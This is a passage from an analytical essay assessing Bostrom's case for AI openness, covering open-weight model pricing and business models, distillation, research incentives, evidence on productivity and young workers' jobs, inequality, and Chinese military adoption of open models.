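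The average price of a token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between January and November. 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the findings, attributes 28% of that fall to users moving to cheaper open models and 33% to reuse of text that the host had already processed, which costs less than new text. Paid use grew 52-fold in the same months, but agents also became much more capable, so the lower price does not account for all of that growth.

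American businesses as a whole have moved less. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), which draws on the company's records of business spending, reports that 5.8% of the businesses that spent money on AI in June used platforms of this kind, up from 4.5% in January. Of those using the platforms in June, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The platforms' users had median AI spending of $248 per employee, about 23 times the median for all businesses that bought AI. Ramp's data miss companies that run open models on their own machines, but they still suggest that cheap open models mostly let experienced users do more and have brought in few newcomers.

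This fits Bostrom's expectation that free software might help technically skilled users most. In a Mozilla survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production, meaning real use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often. The developers' most common complaints about open models were computing costs, security and compliance worries, and the work of maintenance and updates.

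Open models trailed closed ones in general performance by three to four months in late 2026, according to Raschka's index and one from the research group Epoch AI. The gap is wider for hacking, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An average can also hide large differences on particular tasks. Mozilla cites a test that requires finding several facts in a very long text, on which Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. A law firm searching thousands of pages of evidence has a good reason to pay for the closed model.

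Open models also aren't always cheap to run. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compared the cost of running a standard set of tests on the leading models in July. The tests cost about $2,400 on Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 and $5,600 on Claude Fable 5, but only $640 on Grok 4.5 from the American company xAI. Kimi K3 generated about twice as many tokens as the median model. Competition between hosts can remove a seller's markup, but a very large model is still expensive to run.

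### Gains that prices miss

Price comparisons leave out some benefits of openness. An organisation that runs a model on its own computers keeps its records private and still has the model if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or withdraws the product.

Where an organisation's data goes depends on who hosts the model, not on who developed it, but people often misunderstand this. Nagle and Yue met organisations that thought using an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that foreign agents could intercept questions to a Chinese model running on the organisation's own machines. Private hosting does not, however, fix any biases or hidden weaknesses in the model's weights.

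Open models also reach people whom companies find unprofitable to serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. In East Africa, farmers can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, even without a signal. The savings estimate counts these uses as zero because nobody sells a closed version of either service to compare prices with.

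Researchers also benefit, because they can inspect an open model's weights, change them, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. A closed model may change or become unavailable before then. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the models used in research papers from 2026. Of the papers that used a single model family, 44% used an open one, and 87% of those that used several families included at least one open family. Many of these multi-family papers only compared models, so their main results may not have depended on the open one.

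This research depends heavily on a few companies. Qwen alone accounted for half of the open models in the single-family papers, while Google's Gemma appeared in 1.9% of those papers and OpenAI's gpt-oss in 0.7%. If Alibaba stopped releasing new versions of Qwen, researchers would still have the existing ones, but they would soon be studying outdated models.

Open releases spread quickly. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of weekly use in late 2024 to almost 30% in some weeks of 2025, with jumps when major models came out. Users can also leave quickly. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked use on platforms like OpenRouter and found that the share held by Meta's Llama models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, after a disappointing new version. Because users leave a free model when a better one appears, most of the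 benefit depends on somebody continuing to fund the development of new models.

### Who pays for the next model

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that temporary monopolies encourage innovation, because the chance of large profits persuades companies to take expensive risks. Twenty years later, Kenneth Arrow explained that a company pays the full cost of finding a new idea, but if everyone can use the idea freely, most of the benefit goes to others. Companies will then do less research than would be good for society.

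In the example, the closed developer's $300 profit pays for research, and releasing the weights removes that profit. Suppose better models make total welfare grow by 10% a year with the profit and 5% without it. Welfare on the open path starts $125 higher but falls behind after about five years. If it grows by 9% a year instead of 5%, it stays ahead for about 25 years.

| Total welfare per year | Start | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 25 |
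|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, growing 10% | $480 | $773 | $1,245 | $5,201 |
| Open, growing 5% | $605 | $772 | $985 | $2,049 |
| Open, growing 9% | $605 | $931 | $1,432 | $5,217 |

A large loss of research therefore soon outweighs the gain from a low price, while a small loss hardly matters over any period that could be called "near term". Bostrom makes the same point without numbers. Even with growth at 5%, the closed path takes about ten years to produce more cumulative welfare than the open one. If AI far beyond human ability arrives within five years, the lower price would be better over the near term alone, although the world would enter the next period with weaker technology.

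The example assumes that openness slows research, but openness could speed it up by letting researchers combine their ideas. Bostrom illustrates this with a toy model, which he calls too simple to be realistic. Suppose a breakthrough needs three key ideas, and each of ten laboratories has a 20% chance of finding each idea within a year. If all ten work in secret, each has a 0.8% chance of finding all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 8%. If they share everything, they need to find each idea only once between them, and the chance of a breakthrough is about 71%.

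In the model, the gain from sharing would outweigh the loss of most of the research. Three laboratories that share have a 12% chance, which is better than ten working in secret. With two, the chance falls to 5%. Real laboratories are never completely secret, because staff change jobs and competitors study each other's products. The gain from sharing more is therefore smaller than in the model. Bostrom adds that openness would spare companies the cost of negotiating over overlapping patents and the waste of several teams solving the same problem.

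### Reasons to do research without secrecy

Some reasons to pay for research remain even when a company cannot keep the results to itself. Bostrom lists several:

- Doing original research keeps a company's staff skilled enough to understand and use what others discover. Economists call this absorptive capacity.
- Copying takes time, so the company that had the idea enjoys a head start.
- A new idea can raise the value of something else the company owns. A software company may give a program away and charge for technical support.
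- Talented researchers want to publish and build a reputation, so a company that lets them do so finds it easier to hire.

These reasons are weaker for weights than for papers. A competitor may need months to turn a paper into a product, but a hosting company can offer a downloaded model almost immediately. The developer's head start is only the time between launching its own service and publishing the weights, which was twelve days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Complementary products therefore matter more, because competitors can't get them by downloading the weights.

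Even one developer's voluntary release could weaken other companies' incentives to innovate. In a 2003 model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul, as Bostrom describes it, a philanthropist who gives innovations away can reduce growth and welfare by driving out a larger amount of private innovation.

Suppose a donor spends $10 million developing a free product, and companies that had planned to sell something similar cut their research by $15 million because they expect lower profits. Total research falls by $5 million. If the companies cut only $4 million, total research rises by $6 million. The effect depends on whether each donated dollar displaces more or less than one private dollar. Saint-Paul's result holds only for some values of the model's parameters, and it has critics.

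Bostrom thought the danger was smaller for theory and better methods than for a product that "directly competes with commercial alternatives", as a free flagship model does.

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 offers a rough test. Taboga found that shares in two Chinese competitors fell in the days around the release, Zhipu's by 35.1% and MiniMax's by 17.1%. Both companies depend on selling models of about the same standard, and investors seem to have expected them to earn less as a result. This is the first step in Saint-Paul's argument. But the falls don't show that either company cut its research, and semiconductor shares and news of war were also moving markets that week.

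There is little sign of the second step so far. When DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model in January 2025, Nvidia lost 17% of its market value because investors expected demand for chips to fall. But Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion over the following year. The four largest American closed developers' share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from 64% to 23% between January 2025 and July 2026, but their traffic there grew almost fortyfold. Nobody knows how much more they would have invested without open competitors, but open models have not stopped them from growing.

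Taboga compares this with the spread of free software in the 1990s. Established companies feared for their profits, but cheap software helped create the commercial internet, which increased demand for databases, cloud computing and support. Microsoft went from fighting Linux, the free operating system, to selling services that ran on it, but companies whose only product had become free suffered. The comparison holds less well for research, because volunteers could improve much of that software in their spare time, while a leading AI model needs a training run that only a large company or a government can afford.

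### How open-weight developers earn money

A developer of open weights does not automatically earn money when somebody else runs its model. *Flooding the AI Frontier* (bturtel) points out that many American companies host Chinese models and that the Chinese developers get no revenue from this use. The missed revenue could be large. Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

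Developers have still found several ways to earn money from open models. Moonshot sells subscriptions and access to its own service, and larger hosts of Kimi K3 need an agreement with it. Alibaba, Amazon and Nvidia can profit from the computers or chips that free models run on. Bostrom made this point about complementary products, and investors seem to agree. Taboga found that in the days when Zhipu lost a third of its value, Alibaba fell by only 0.7% and Tencent by 1.3%. Both also develop open models, but they have other businesses to rely on.

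Releasing a model's weights can also help when its developer lacks the computing power to meet demand. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after announcing Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing power. Once the weights were out, other companies could serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away. Those customers might then build their software around Kimi, though they could switch to another model just as easily.

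The income is still small compared with that of the closed leaders. Taboga puts Moonshot's annual recurring revenue at $300 million in June 2026, while Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion two months later, over 200 times as much, though the two companies' models are only months apart. Openness is only one cause of the gap, since Moonshot also charges less, has fewer chips and faces customers who distrust Chinese suppliers. A lack of users does not explain it, because Chinese models had led OpenRouter in weekly use for 30 weeks in a row by late November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

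The evidence is mixed on whether such companies struggle to raise capital. Moonshot was reportedly planning a stock market listing at about $30 billion, or 100 times its annual revenue. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the investment firm Wing VC, values the Chinese companies that do little besides develop open models at about $160 billion combined. Investors in this field have reasons to be optimistic in public, and Zhipu's fall shows how quickly they can change their minds. For now, chips may be harder to get than money. In May 2026, the United States extended its export controls to any buyer with a Chinese parent company, wherever the buyer is based.

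These valuations assume profits that have yet to appear. If investors lose patience, the companies may close their best models or charge more. DeepSeek raised its prices in August, at least doubling what it charges for output. But if a developer charges more for a model it has already released openly, other hosts can offer the same model for less, so the stronger temptation is to keep the next model closed.

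### Learning from closed models

Open developers can keep up more cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. They avoid part of the cost of working out how to do the tasks well, because the stronger model's developer has already paid it.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude. It reported more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges, and attributed about 3.4 million of them to Moonshot. Moonshot's exchanges concerned reasoning, coding and software tool use, the areas in which Kimi K3 later did best. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3, and no court has ruled on the accusation.

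Taboga gives two reasons to doubt that copying alone can produce a model as good as the original. One is that small errors accumulate over long tasks. If a copy departs from the original's path with probability ε at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. If ε is 1%, that chance is about 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. The original has learned through trial and error how to recover from its own mistakes. The copy was trained mostly on successful work, so it may fail to recover once it has gone wrong.

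Closed developers can also make copying harder by showing customers only a summary of the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes before it answers. Ordinary users lose little from this. But a copy may still do well on short tests, and an open developer can add trial-and-error training of its own. It is unknown how much of the open models' progress comes from distillation.

How much open developers depend on distillation matters for Bostrom's second premise. If they depend on it heavily, their rapid catching up is evidence that AI spreads fast, but it is little evidence of whether openness advances the best models. Requiring every model to be open could then slow everyone down by removing the profits that pay for the models others copy. If open developers could do nearly as well without distillation, losing the closed developers would mean losing less research.

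### Fewer published ideas

Ideas now flow unevenly between open and closed developers. Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes several of their advances in model design and training as industry standards. Closed developers can use these advances, so openness at one company can speed up research at another that shares nothing.

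Nathan Lambert says the leading American laboratories contribute less to open research than they did when Bostrom wrote. Companies evidently give less weight to talented researchers' wish to publish when a method is worth billions of dollars, and distillation gives them another reason to hide how their models work.

Bostrom's estimate that opening existing research would have only a small effect is therefore out of date. More of the best work is now secret, so a leading laboratory that published its methods would help others more than it would have in 2017. It would also give up more of its lead, which makes it less likely to publish voluntarily.

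## Whether faster AI progress is good for people in the near term

Even if openness speeds up AI progress, it's a benefit only if people are better off with faster progress. Bostrom's near-term argument depends mostly on the premise that they are, which he supports mainly by comparing AI with earlier technology.

### The comparison with earlier automation

As a first approximation, Bostrom treats near-term AI as a continuation of automation. A good deal of technical change has reduced the demand for some kinds of work, and over time the economic gains have far outweighed the losses. He expects the same of AI. To think otherwise, he writes, seems to entail a "generally luddite position", on which perhaps most new technology does more harm than good. (The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.)

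This is a good reply to a complaint that applies to every machine, such as that AI takes jobs. It doesn't answer someone who thinks most technology is good but AI is an exception, and who can say what makes AI different.

The comparison also has a timing problem. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that average height seems to have fallen early in the Industrial Revolution, for reasons that remain unclear. The large gains in health and income came later, after new social policies and a long period of growth. If AI progress follows the same pattern and the near term lasts only five or ten years, much of the harm could fall within that period and much of the gain after it.

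AI might change work faster than earlier automation did. Farm work declined over generations, so many families left it when the children chose other jobs. A change that takes ten years affects people in the middle of their careers. Bengio and colleagues find that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, and that at least 700 million use the leading systems every week. But using AI is easier than reorganising work around it. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most American firms used AI lightly or not at all.

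The breadth of AI's abilities may matter more. Tractors could replace farmhands but not factory bookkeepers, so farmhands had other work to move to. A general-purpose model can take on parts of accounting, translation, programming and customer service at the same time, so someone who loses one office job may find that the obvious alternatives are shrinking too.

The gains may also go to fewer people. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Earlier technologies also made some owners very rich, but competition eventually passed much of the gain on through lower prices and higher wages. That may happen again, though share prices can't show whether it will.

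### Bostrom's two examples

Bostrom hoped that automated vehicles would eventually prevent most of the world's 1.2 million road deaths a year. The World Health Organization's estimate for 2021 was still 1.19 million. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers and regret the resistance to them. But replacing the world's cars takes money, permission and a lot of time, and publishing a better algorithm would do little to help with any of these.

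Bostrom based his forecast of several trillion dollars a year by 2025 on McKinsey Global Institute's *Disruptive technologies*, which put the potential impact of twelve technologies at $14 trillion to $33 trillion a year. He listed five of them, together worth $10 trillion to $20 trillion, and warned that AI would not be responsible for all of that impact. The largest of the five was the automation of knowledge work, at $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion.

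AI's measured contribution has been far smaller. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to American productivity since 2019, according to the Chinese news report *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026). In an economy of about $34 trillion, that is roughly $170 billion a year. The world economy is about four times as large, so even if every other country had gained in proportion, the total would be under $1 trillion.

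The comparison is a little unfair to McKinsey, which called its estimate "neither predictive nor comprehensive" and expected much of the value to go to consumers. GDP doesn't measure some of that value. If a free chatbot saves someone an hour of searching, they are better off, but GDP may not rise. Still, anyone who used the figure in 2017 to predict the timing of the gains would have been too optimistic.

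### Growth and productivity

Furman's November analysis used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to compare the economy with and without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on these buildings and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumed that three-quarters of it went on imports, which don't add to American GDP. On that assumption, construction and equipment had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Adding the stock market boom, which encourages people to spend more, brought the figure to about 0.6%.

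These numbers measure spending on building AI, not how much AI benefits people. Building a data centre raises GDP by the same amount even if the centre turns out to be useless. If construction stopped and the gains in AI stocks disappeared, the model predicts that growth would fall by about half a percentage point the following year. Furman cautions in *What If* that this model tends to produce small effects and may understate them.

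The lasting benefit, if there is one, should appear in productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work. Furman calls the signs so far "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find a small effect, and think the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. In February, Ma (2026) reported a much more optimistic view in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. But in July, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told 冯 that productivity growth had slowed again and that there had been no AI miracle.

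Productivity gains from AI could still grow after a slow start. In the interview with 冯, Furman divided companies into three groups. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use AI well and are clearly more productive. Most have not yet used it on any scale. The rest have hired people to experiment with it but produce no more than before, so their measured productivity has fallen. If those companies succeed, today's figures understate what even today's models can do. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, while some people in Silicon Valley expect 10% a year. Furman's forecast would leave output per hour about 10% higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been.

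More than two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI by early 2026, but the economic effects were still limited, according to Banque de France's *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises*. The firms expected larger productivity gains and moderate job losses over the next three years. They did not expect to cut their prices significantly, so customers have little reason for now to expect a share of the gains.

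Some costs have already reached people who never use AI. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the New York Federal Reserve, reports that demand from AI companies has pushed up prices in the supply chain and that buyers of consumer electronics are starting to pay more as a result. Carollo and colleagues think the effect is large enough to raise overall inflation.

The most convincing benefits are in science, which GDP measures poorly. Carollo and colleagues point to the recent "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. In 2020, researchers gave AlphaFold a fair test, using proteins whose structures laboratories had worked out but not published. Its typical error was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with almost three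 for the next best method.

AlphaFold is also a case where openness plainly helped. DeepMind published the code and weights in 2021, so laboratories that could never have built the system could run it on their own proteins. But a predicted structure is an early step towards a medicine, and patients benefit only if the later steps succeed.

### Jobs and young workers

AI can reduce employment by doing people's tasks, or increase it by making their work cheaper and so more in demand. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury's DG Trésor, describes the net effect as still uncertain. Suppose AI lets a radiologist read twice as many scans. Hospitals would then need 50% more radiologists if they ordered three times as many scans, but 25% fewer if they ordered only one and a half times as many. Mihov says demand for radiologists has risen, although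 people once expected AI to make them useless.

Research on earlier kinds of AI supports Bostrom's comparison. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, found that French firms increased their employment and sales after adopting AI. Employment grew where firms used AI for computer security and fell where they used it for administration. But the data end in 2020, before chatbots could do much office work.

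The most closely watched evidence on newer systems comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. It ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, and compared employment in the more and less exposed occupations.

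They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), which is the paper's headline figure.

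The gap came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing more of them. Employment fell where people mainly used AI to do a task for them, and held steady or grew where they used it to help with their own work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. One possible reason is that a model can learn what is in textbooks and manuals more easily than what people pick up on the job, and new graduates have mostly textbook knowledge.

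Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue in EIG's *Looking for the Ladder* that the more likely cause is the sharp rise in interest rates that began in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology companies. But they concede that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller difference. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. A working paper by Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu found no significant, general fall in the hiring of recent American graduates, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA devait frapper durement les jeunes diplômés* (2026).

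A similar pattern has appeared in Europe. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, combined official records of hiring and departures with a survey of firms' AI use. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed between November 2022 and March 2026. That is about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations.

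Young people's permanent contracts in those jobs also ended 23% less often than before, compared with 6% less often in the least exposed occupations. Total employment at firms that used AI heavily was not significantly different from employment elsewhere. Young French people who already had jobs were therefore fairly safe, but those looking for a first job had fewer openings.

In Sweden, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to generative AI fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed ones, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. The researchers compared jobs within the same employer, so a struggling company can't explain the difference. They attribute the general fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy.

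Together, these studies make it plausible that AI is already keeping some young people from starting their careers. They don't suggest that it is reducing overall employment, so Bostrom's comparison with automation has held up reasonably well at that level. But growth elsewhere compensates a 23-year-old translator who can't find work only if it creates a job they can do or pays for some other help. Employers may also regret saving money by hiring fewer trainees if this leaves them short of experienced staff in ten years.

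### How much of this is due to openness

None of these studies separates open models from closed ones. In the United States, most of what they measure must come from closed models. Carollo and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of consumers who used AI used open models. Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied on records of how people use Claude, a closed model, to identify which occupations AI was automating.

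Openness should be credited only with the difference it makes. Suppose AI's yearly benefit starts at zero and rises by $100 billion each year, while its yearly harm rises by $60 billion. Now suppose more openness makes both the benefits and the harms arrive three months earlier.

| Totals over five years | Benefit | Harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra openness | $1,250 billion | $750 billion | $500 billion |
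| Everything three months earlier | $1,375 billion | $825 billion | $550 billion |

Openness adds $50 billion, a tenth of AI's $500 billion net gain. It is responsible for neither the whole gain nor all of the $750 billion in harm. If the harms exceeded the benefits, the same three-month speedup would make things worse.

The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that openness changes only the timing. That may be roughly true for a research paper. Downloadable weights also change who can use a model and what they can do with it, so their share of both the harm and the benefit could be much more than a tenth. For example, a community might use them to build a tool that no company would have sold, which is a bigger gain than getting something three months sooner.

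### Inequality

Bostrom thinks people should discuss inequality as part of a wider debate about technology, in which hardly anyone wants to stop progress and most of the disagreement is about how to spread the gains. He adds that openness might itself affect inequality. Free software helps people who could not have paid for it, provided it does something they need and they have the hardware and skill to use it. But open-source software may suit skilled users best, so if it displaces some commercial products, people with little money and little technical skill could even end up worse off.

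People need less skill to benefit from open software when someone else manages it for them. Bostrom gives the example of a person whose website runs on Linux. A trained administrator looks after the system, so the owner doesn't need to know what Linux is. An app built on an open model can help an unskilled user in the same way, if the company behind it passes on some of its savings.

AI has tended to narrow productivity differences between people in the same occupation. Nurski and Ruer (2024), in *Exposure to Generative Artificial Intelligence in the European Labour Market*, reviewed the early research and found that the least experienced or least skilled workers consistently gained the most productivity. This is compatible with the payroll results, because AI can make a new employee much better at the job while the employer hires fewer new employees. Studies of people at work measure only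 the first effect.

Openness also affects who profits. Free model weights move income from the developer to users, but the companies that make chips or rent out computers keep theirs. So openness can reduce the dominance of a few AI laboratories without doing much to spread ownership of these companies, and their shareholders would still do better than people who own no shares in them.

### Lower-income countries

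Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but likely less than 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for "responsible openness" of models and fair access to data and computing power. People who can download a model's weights for free still need electricity, an internet connection or a suitable device, and someone who can set the system up.

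Poor countries may also have less to lose at first. IEDP's *Generative AI and Jobs*, a summary of research by the International Labour Organization, describes large job losses there as unlikely, because infrastructure and skills are lacking and adopting AI is expensive compared with local wages. If a system costs more than a clerk's pay, a company gains little from it and has little reason to automate the job. People who do office work for foreign clients could be at greater risk, because those clients can adopt AI even if the local economy doesn't.

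The case that openness helps poorer countries relies more on examples than on measured effects on income or health. One example is the crop-disease models that run on East African farmers' phones. Those models are small, though, and most people in poorer countries could use the largest open models only through a hosting company, much as they would use a closed one.

### Institutions and the pace of change

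Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will determine how quickly AI affects society. For instance, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but patients will still wait years for clinical trials. They think the useful question is how to speed up drug testing.

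Electricity had a similar history. Before it, a large central engine drove a factory's machinery through belts. Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee that electrification made a different kind of factory possible, but only for manufacturers willing to redesign theirs. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, also compares AI with electricity and the internet. On this view, Bostrom's comparison with automation is safer, because slow change gives workers and governments more time to adjust.

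Slow adoption makes early access less valuable. A hospital that needs two years to change its procedures gains little from getting a model three months sooner. Openness would help it more by letting its staff adapt the model to their work, test it themselves, and keep the same version for as long as they need it.

The delays affect some users more than others. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own doctors before it uses a new model on patients, while a fraudster needs no one's approval. A release could therefore bring some of its harms within weeks and many of its benefits over years, which would make its overall effect worse in the near term than over a longer period. Some good uses can also start immediately. For example, a mathematician can try a new model the day it comes out and have a computer check the proof.

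Many AI company leaders expect superintelligent AI to remove these obstacles. If they are right, speed is worth far more than Kapoor and colleagues allow, and so is the time left to prepare for such a system. The evidence up to December 2026 fits the slower picture better in most of the economy, though not in mathematics or programming, where a computer can often check the result. A government that wanted AI's medical benefits sooner might gain more by improving clinical trials than by persuading an AI laboratory to publish.

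## Military uses

Among the areas of concern that Bostrom asked governments to monitor, military use has the worst outcome that is easiest to imagine. Bostrom mentions that AI could lead to arms races and make war easier. He also cites a fear that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, raised in 2015, that AI might give terrorists and assassins new tools. But he also mentions the hope that automated weapons will kill fewer bystanders or change international politics for the better. Both open and closed military AI could have these effects, so the relevant question is how much openness adds to them.

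### What openness might add

In an arms race, each country builds weapons because its rivals do. Open models help countries that are behind catch up, which gives the leaders a reason to hurry. Open models may also reduce suspicion a little, since an army that can run its rival's model has less need to guess what that model can do. But the army learns only about the published model, not what the rival has secretly trained it to do with its own military data.

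Leaders may find it easier to start a war if machines take most of the risks on their side. Openness could extend this effect to countries that could never have built the machines themselves. It could also deter attacks by helping small countries defend themselves cheaply. Wars are rare and have many causes, so nobody is likely to measure either effect soon.

The number of civilians killed depends on how many strikes an army carries out as well as how accurate they are. Suppose an army kills 10 bystanders in every 100 strikes. Better guidance halves that rate but makes drones so useful that the army carries out 300 strikes instead of 100. The strikes then kill 15 bystanders. Free software lowers the cost of guidance, so it could increase both accuracy and the number of strikes.

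### Who gains from a release

Companies in the United States and China train leading models, and the two countries' armed forces can get those models whether or not anyone publishes them. Anthropic's Claude is closed, yet the Pentagon ran it on classified networks as part of a toolkit from the software company Palantir, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) also relies on commercial developers. A US State Department spokesperson said in 2025 that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, according to CTech's *China’s next-generation weapons*, which carried a Reuters investigation. If that is right, the PLA did not need a public release to get DeepSeek's help. Dario Amodei also thinks that the military power of authoritarian states does not depend on open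 release.

Publishing a model still saves these armies some time, because any contractor can start work without first making a deal with the developer. CSET notes that the PLA favours prototypes and fast purchasing, and models that anyone can download suit that approach.

Most countries and weapons firms cannot train a leading model, so they have more to gain from open models than those that can. A closed supplier could cut them off during a war, which can't happen with a model that runs on their own machines.

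Armed groups would gain the same independence, and they need it more because no company would knowingly sell to them. But they are the least able to turn a model into a weapon.

Weights are only one part of a weapon. To hit a moving vehicle, a drone needs a camera, a chip small enough to carry, a model trained to recognise the target, and controls that turn the model's output into steering. The largest open models can't run on a drone. Even for laboratory work, the hardware can be harder to get than the model. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked suppliers for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run DeepSeek and Qwen models in research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. The weights were free to download, but the chips were under American export controls. McFaul and Bresnick found this request among thousands of PLA procurement documents in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's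 Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

### Chinese military use

The first case to draw wide attention involved an American model. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters on a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of them under the PLA's leading research body. The researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 to process intelligence and answer questions for people planning operations, and called the result ChatBIT. They wrote that it beat some models that were about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not say how they measured this or whether ChatBIT had entered service.

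The researchers fine-tuned ChatBIT on only 100,000 military dialogues. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, since fine-tuning always takes far less data than the original training, and Meta had an interest in playing the story down. Still, 100,000 dialogues are more likely to teach a model military vocabulary than to make it a good planner. ChatBIT is good evidence that researchers linked to the PLA could adapt an American model without permission, but not that doing so had any effect in combat. The same goes for a second paper, in which two researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic interference.

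Chinese models soon offered an alternative. By October 2025, Reuters had seen a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. The state arms company Norinco had also shown a self-driving military support vehicle that travelled at 50 kilometres an hour and, it said, ran on DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. At more than 200 scenarios a second, the language model is unlikely to have reasoned at length about each one, and its speed does not mean the assessments were good.

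McFaul and Bresnick give a wider picture of what the PLA wants. In August 2025, one unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, extract information and analyse flight paths. The PLA also requested a system to control a group of unmanned vehicles and another to support propaganda and "psychological attack". They caution that public documents are not enough to make comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

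A tender shows only that somebody asked for a product. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, found that a number of defence companies had gone on to win contracts for AI tools. A contract is closer to actual use than a tender, but the company may not deliver, the tool may not work, or soldiers may ignore it.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a joint investigation. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the committees found that the PLA had explored running DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on isolated internal networks to write software and run agents, and that it was interested in using AI for medical records. They also found that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's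 headquarters several times, most recently in August. What they discussed is unknown. If Zhipu is working with the unit directly, it makes little difference to the unit whether Zhipu publishes its weights.

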